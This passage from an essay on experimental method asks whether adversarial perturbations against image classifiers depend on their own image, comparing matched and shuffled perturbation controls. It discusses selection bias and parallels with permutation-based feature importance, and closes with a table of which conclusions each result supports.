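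The gap would be smaller if success depended mainly on the image. For example, suppose 60% of the images can be attacked successfully with any perturbation and the rest with none. Keeping only the successes would then leave only images from the first group, so both rates would be 100%.

*Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2021) provides evidence of how much images differ. The study started with the 19,025 ImageNet validation images that seven networks all classified correctly. Random noise or a change in contrast changed at least one network's classification for 9,615 of these images, about half. These changes stayed within the attacks' limit of 38 out of 255.

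They then tested whether perturbations computed on one network fooled the others, and found that attacks on the fragile half of the images succeeded far more often. An image was also easier to attack when the network's top two labels had similar probabilities. For projected gradient descent, the ratio of the second-highest probability to the highest correlated at 0.58 with the number of successful transfers and at −0.64 with the size of perturbation needed. An experimenter who keeps only the successful attacks will therefore tend to keep images that are easy to fool. Other images' perturbations probably fool them more easily too, which would raise the shuffled rate as well, so the size of the artificial gap is hard to predict.

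Ozbulak and colleagues drew 1,000 images at random, 10,000 times, and found that the success rate could differ by up to 12.5 percentage points between the lowest and highest draws. Ordinary sampling error explains most of this difference. If the true rate is near 50%, a sample of 1,000 has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the lowest and highest of 10,000 samples are typically almost eight standard errors apart, or about 12 points. But a single draw would usually be within about three points of the true rate. The matched and shuffled batches also contain the same images, which removes much of this variation from the comparison.

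Repeated attempts can also favour the matched batch. When an attack failed, Ozbulak and colleagues chose a new target label and tried again, up to five times. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed on the original image 97% of the time. That perturbation might still have only a 50% chance of success on any other image. They also saved the smallest successful perturbations, so anyone shuffling them would have to rescale them first.

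Choosing images only by the model's answers on the clean versions avoids the selection effect. The attack should also have the same fixed number of attempts on every image. If it has five, a fair comparison would also use five donors for each recipient and count the best result.

### Inputs that no attack would produce

If the experiment passes all these checks, the remaining question is what the gap means. A debate about measuring feature importance in statistical models raises a similar question. To find out how much a model relies on one column of a data table, such as age, an analyst can shuffle that column, leave the others alone and measure how much worse the predictions get. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou argue against this practice in *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*.

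Shuffling one column creates combinations that don't occur in real data. As Hooker and Mentch (2019) point out in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, shuffling pregnancy status in a table that also records sex makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. The model has no data on pregnant men, so its predictions for them may be poor, and the analyst may mistake the extra errors for evidence that pregnancy status is important.

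To measure the effect, Hooker and Mentch simulated data with ten features, five of them equally important. When two of those five had a correlation of 0.9, random forests and neural networks ranked them above the other three. The two also often ranked above a feature whose true weight was 20% higher.

A shuffled perturbation creates strange inputs too, such as a truck with faint changes that follow the outline of a cat. The model may misclassify the truck only because the picture is unusual, and the noise batch may not reveal this because random noise has no outlines. Such errors raise the shuffled error rate and make the pairing look less important, whereas errors on strange inputs make a shuffled feature column look more important. They are therefore a reason to doubt a small pairing effect, but not a large one.

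Shuffling perturbations also changes how realistic the data are less than shuffling a column does. Shuffling a column turns real rows into unrealistic ones, but an image with its own adversarial perturbation is already unlike an ordinary photograph. If all the perturbations have the same norm after clipping, the matched and shuffled images are equally far from their clean versions in that norm.

Hooker and Mentch prove that correlations between features don't affect the importance scores for a linear model fitted by least squares. But for perturbations, random donors gave a badly misleading result even with the linear classifier for 3s and 7s.

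One remedy for features is to restrict the shuffling. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) convert every feature to a normal distribution, predict each one from the others, and shuffle only the part that the prediction leaves unexplained. They then convert the values back, which keeps them within the range of the original data. In an example with two features with a correlation of 0.95, ordinary shuffling created points far from any real data, while restricted shuffling created points that stayed among the original ones. Restricted shuffling measures only what a feature adds to the information in the others.

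Choosing donors of the same class, or with a similar layout, restricts a shuffled control in much the same way. It makes the combinations less strange but narrows the question being tested. Hooker and Mentch also recommend retraining the model with the feature removed or shuffled, but this has no direct equivalent here because the experimenter wants to know how an attack works on an existing model.

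### From the pairing to the picture

A large pairing effect in a sound experiment shows that the attack depends on the pairing, at least for the type of donor tested. Showing that it depends on image content takes more evidence, because the effect could come from the label, pixel alignment, the local gradient, texture or what the picture shows.

Examining what the perturbation does to its own image can help narrow this down. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) distinguishes between weakening existing structure in an image and adding new structure. A universal perturbation has to rely mainly on adding structure, because it can't cancel details in images the attacker hasn't seen. Training a network on perturbations shared by several images made it particularly robust to universal perturbations but less robust to image-specific ones. The paper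 suggests that the distinction between weakening and adding structure may explain this result.

An experimenter could look for weakened structure by measuring the correlation between each perturbation and the fine detail in its own image. If the perturbation cancels that detail, it should be dark where the detail is light and vice versa, so the correlation should be negative, and close to zero with the detail in other images. This pattern would be good evidence that the perturbation acts on something in the picture, but not that it acts on the features that identify the object. To test the latter, the experimenter could apply only the part of the perturbation inside the object's outline, as Menn and colleagues did.

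If the shuffled perturbations work almost as well as the matched ones, comparing the perturbations with each other is more useful. Park and colleagues computed several universal perturbations for the same target from different starting points, and the patterns looked alike. If perturbations from different donors also looked alike, that would suggest they share a universal pattern. The experimenter could then extract the common part and test it on new images.

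The table below gives the conclusions each result supports if the perturbations have the same norm after clipping, nobody selected the images by whether the attack worked, and the matched rate is well above the noise rate but below 100%. If the noise and clean rates are about equal, a shuffled rate near both belongs in the second row.

| Shuffled error rate | Conclusion allowed | Conclusion not allowed | Next test |
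|---|---|---|---|
| near the matched rate | most of the attack's effect doesn't need the original pairing | one perturbation would work on every image, or the image has no influence on which wrong label the model gives | try donors from other classes, add single perturbations to new images, and record which wrong labels appear |
| near the noise rate | with these donors, nearly all of the effect beyond general damage needs the original pairing | the attack depends on what the picture shows, or the model has no universal weakness | use donors with the same label, then shift each image together with its own perturbation by one pixel |
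| near the clean rate, with the noise rate clearly higher | on average, other images' perturbations cause fewer errors than noise of the same size | the perturbations have no effect on other images | check the spread of the margin changes, because some perturbations may push recipients towards the correct label while others push them away |
| between the noise and matched rates | part of the effect needs the original pairing, on average and for this choice of donors | each perturbation is part universal and part image-specific, in the same proportion | test every perturbation on every image, and see whether the failures follow particular donors, recipients or classes |
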